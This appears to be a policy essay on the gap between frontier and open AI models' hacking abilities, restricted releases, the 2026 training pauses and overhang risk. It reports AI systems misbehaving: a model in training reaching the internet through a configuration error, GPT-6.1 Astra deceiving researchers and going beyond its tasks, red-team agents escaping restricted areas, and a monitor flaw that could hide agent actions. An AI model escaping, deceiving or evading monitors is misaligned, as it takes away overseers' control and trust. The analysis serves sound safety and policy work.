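|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | general ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | attacks on practice networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It's hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its range has since narrowed. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lag is almost twice as long as public tests indicate.

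AISI warns against applying its figure of four to seven months to other capabilities, so a biosecurity agency can't use it. AISI also doesn't know whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, so a network operator should treat the figure as a planning assumption.

The buffer also differs between kinds of attack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in July. Given 41 known faults in a browser component, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for about 20. But it completed the whole attack on the 32-step practice network in one of ten runs. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. Small, badly defended companies therefore had little or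 no buffer left by the end of July, though browser makers still had some.

### Comparing the buffer with repair time

The team in the earlier example can fix 100 software faults a month and suddenly starts receiving 400 a month. It needs 15 months to clear its queue if its extra staff start after six months, but only two and a half months if they start after one. If attackers get the same fault-finding tool after seven months, the slower team still has 1,600 known faults to repair, while the faster team cleared its queue four and a half months earlier.

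Two more months of buffer would still leave the slow team with 1,200 faults to repair. Hiring sooner would help much more, because each month's delay in hiring adds two and a half months to the total repair time. The team needs its new staff at work within about 12 weeks to finish in seven months, or within seven weeks to finish in four. If companies then test each patch for six weeks, even the quick team's last repairs would reach users after nearly four months, at the end of a short buffer.

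The real figures for 2026 are worse. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a buffer of four to seven months would have ended between early August and early November. On 2 November, about an eighth of the open-source faults Anthropic had reported had a known patch. Legislation fits even less well within that period. The EU's Digital Omnibus passed quickly for a law, and it still took just over eight months.

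Publishing a fix can also shorten the time defenders have. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla updates Firefox automatically, so the gap between publishing a fix and users receiving it is short. The gap was much longer for Brotli, a widely used compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's maintainers corrected a flaw in the source code in February without knowing it was dangerous, and they released no new version until OpenAI told them about the danger in the autumn.

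### Restricting who can use a model

OpenAI gave defenders early access to GPT-6 Astra and released a weaker version to everyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. The rating means that the model, with suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

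Some organisations could use Astra from 3 September, and Willison noted that OpenAI promised it to paying customers within days. But the public version refuses advanced hacking work. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for that work, with members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, to follow. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting faults. Ordinary users therefore waited days for the general abilities, but most people still have no authorised access to the dangerous ones.

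Refusals are only a partial barrier. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of ways to bypass the safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten different ways would get through about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones. Still, a refusal rate is better evidence of how much effort an attacker needs than of whether a determined attacker will succeed.

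OpenAI admits that the safeguards may also stop legitimate security work. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Their case gets stronger as open models improve, because a restriction protects nobody once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Developers should therefore set a date to review each restriction and loosen it when open models catch up.

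Early access is useful only if it leads to repairs. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 serious new faults in Firefox and working attacks for 948 faults in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux faults to the maintainers with proposed patches. Someone still has to check the patches, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but a good draft patch saves a volunteer more time than a bare report.

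Chinese developers have begun to stage their releases too. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks and at first limited its most sensitive functions to selected partners. Such limits are hard to enforce once the weights are public. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding faults but completed only 130 attack-building tasks in a timed test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

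All these restrictions depend on nobody stealing the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without refusals or monitoring, and the buffer ends at once for everyone the thief shares the weights with. Competitors can also distil a model by training their own on its answers, and OpenAI reports more attempts to do this. Restricting access makes distillation harder because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't query.

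### What the pauses covered

A pause in training postpones the next capability, giving defenders more time to deal with the last one. It also gives the company that pauses time to repair its own safeguards, which was the main purpose of the pauses in 2026. A pause doesn't delay the spread of a capability that already exists. If the leading companies stop for six weeks and everyone else continues, their six-month lead could shrink to four and a half months.

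| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | smaller-scale training and tests | two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | smaller-scale work under stricter controls | until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | training and evaluation of its most capable models | releases of finished models | 11 days |
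| OpenAI, from 28 September | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | release of GPT-6.1 Sol | permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days |
| Anthropic, from November | pre-training of its next main model | smaller internal research | at least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to separate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

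The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI kept releasing models during the pause, though a reader of the headlines could easily have thought the company had stopped altogether. According to its release list, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence", on 29 September.

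OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was milder in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, saying the model didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

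On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no incident prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors.

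### The dispute over slowing together

If a company pauses alone, a six-week delay can use up most of its lead, since the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Someone can support preparing a way to verify a pause even if they doubt that one is needed now.

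Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Part of the plan, embedded evaluators, has since begun. But Anthropic's own record shows that voluntary promises may be unreliable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

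In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, adds that he wants the government to be able to block training or releases. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest pause he proposes for everyone. This fits his view that a company can't go far alone, but it also means that nobody has yet tried the longer pause. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

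David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators while small ones can't. This objection carries weight against rules for every customised model a business uses. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly affect the few companies that can use a new model to build a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI both have money at stake, and a public listing gives Anthropic's shareholders a new reason to care about rules that burden its competitors. But OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard.

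President Trump opposes any slowdown. He vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list his opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with the profit motive and the White House's desire to keep its edge over China. Z.ai's progress lends some support to the concern about China. A year-long American pause could let Chinese developers catch up entirely, but a six-week pause could not if the lag is really four months or more. Chinese companies would also slow down when the Americans do if they rely partly on distilling American models.

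Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Individual delays like this one let companies fix faults they can see, but they work less well for risks that fall on outsiders, because the company bears the whole burden of waiting and gets only part of the benefit.

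By early December Congress had passed no law on any of this. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Such a review can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, but it doesn't affect when the buffer ends.

### Could a pause make the next jump larger?

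Opponents of pauses often warn of an overhang, meaning computing power and know-how that accumulate while developers are not allowed to use them for a larger model. Factories keep making chips during a pause, and researchers keep improving their methods on small models. When the pause ends, developers can put all the new chips and methods into a larger model at once.

At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a company that releases a model every three months gains 3.5 points with each release. If all large training runs stopped for a year while chips and methods kept improving as fast as before, the first model after the pause would, in the worst case, be 14 points better than the last one before it. That is more than twice the gain from o1-preview in 2024. The jump would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the year that passed from the year's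 worth of progress. But an institution would face four releases' worth of progress at once, without the chance to practice on the first three.

By the same calculation, the argument matters little for the pauses of 2026, because eleven days of progress is 0.4 points and six weeks is 1.6, both less than an ordinary step between models. Even after a year's pause, the new model would only return to the old trend, so no capability would arrive earlier than it would have without the pause, and most would arrive later. People who used the year to repair software would be better off, but those who waited for the next model before acting would be worse off, since the warning signs would also have stopped during the pause.

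Part of the overhang may also never build up. Companies would buy fewer chips for training if they expected a long pause, though they might buy them anyway to serve customers. Some improvements in method can only be tested on large models, so a pause in training such models would delay them. But if only some developers paused, the others could use their new chips immediately, and leaders who paused would lose ground to them while still building up an overhang.

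If the overhang is the main worry, developers could resume in stages, for example by limiting each new training run to a fixed increase over the last and testing the result before starting the next. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman propose could work this way. Each company would then have expensive chips that it was not allowed to use for its largest model, and would be more tempted to break the agreement with every delivery of chips. Before the pause begins, inspectors would need a way to measure how much computing power a training run uses. The July letter asks for this kind of tool.

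Restricted release can also create an overhang, because people outside the company see all of a private model's progress at once when it is released. Defenders with early access avoid this, as would an institution that received the private test results. A company that holds back a model should therefore tell those at risk what the model can do.

### Checking that the time was used

A pause or a delayed release has downsides, so whoever asks for one should write down beforehand what must be finished before it ends and who will check it. Without such a list, a company can resume on the planned date and present whatever it did in the meantime as progress.

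Anthropic's account of its current delay mostly describes effort rather than results. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees are following, and the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It trains sensitive models on isolated computers to protect the weights. These are sensible uses of six weeks, but the 18,000 figure can't be judged without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain and how serious they are. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, which leaves the decision to the company.

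OpenAI produced better evidence in September by having teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their restricted areas, moved between systems and reached the internet, and that it made repairs as a result. OpenAI says it has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A convincing check would repeat the same attack after the repairs, with at least as much computing power and outsiders in charge. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified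 the repairs by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

The August pause had mixed results. OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its network controls, yet less than five weeks after the announcement a model got past them through a configuration error. OpenAI contained the escape. The pause may have been too short, or the staff may have worked on other faults first. Judging the pause fairly would require comparing the number and severity of incidents per month before and after it. Monitoring would have to be the same in both periods, because better monitoring can detect more incidents even when a company has become safer.

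Outside the AI companies, the clearest evidence that the extra time was used would be faster repairs. Maintainers' daily fixes for AI-reported faults roughly doubled between the spring and November, so they may have made some use of the time, though the two counts come from different sources and new reports still arrived much faster than fixes. A hospital can similarly record how long its patches take to install and how many of its devices nobody can repair, first on the day a leading model manages a dangerous task and again on the day an open model does. If neither figure has fallen by the second date, the time between the two dates has not helped its patients.
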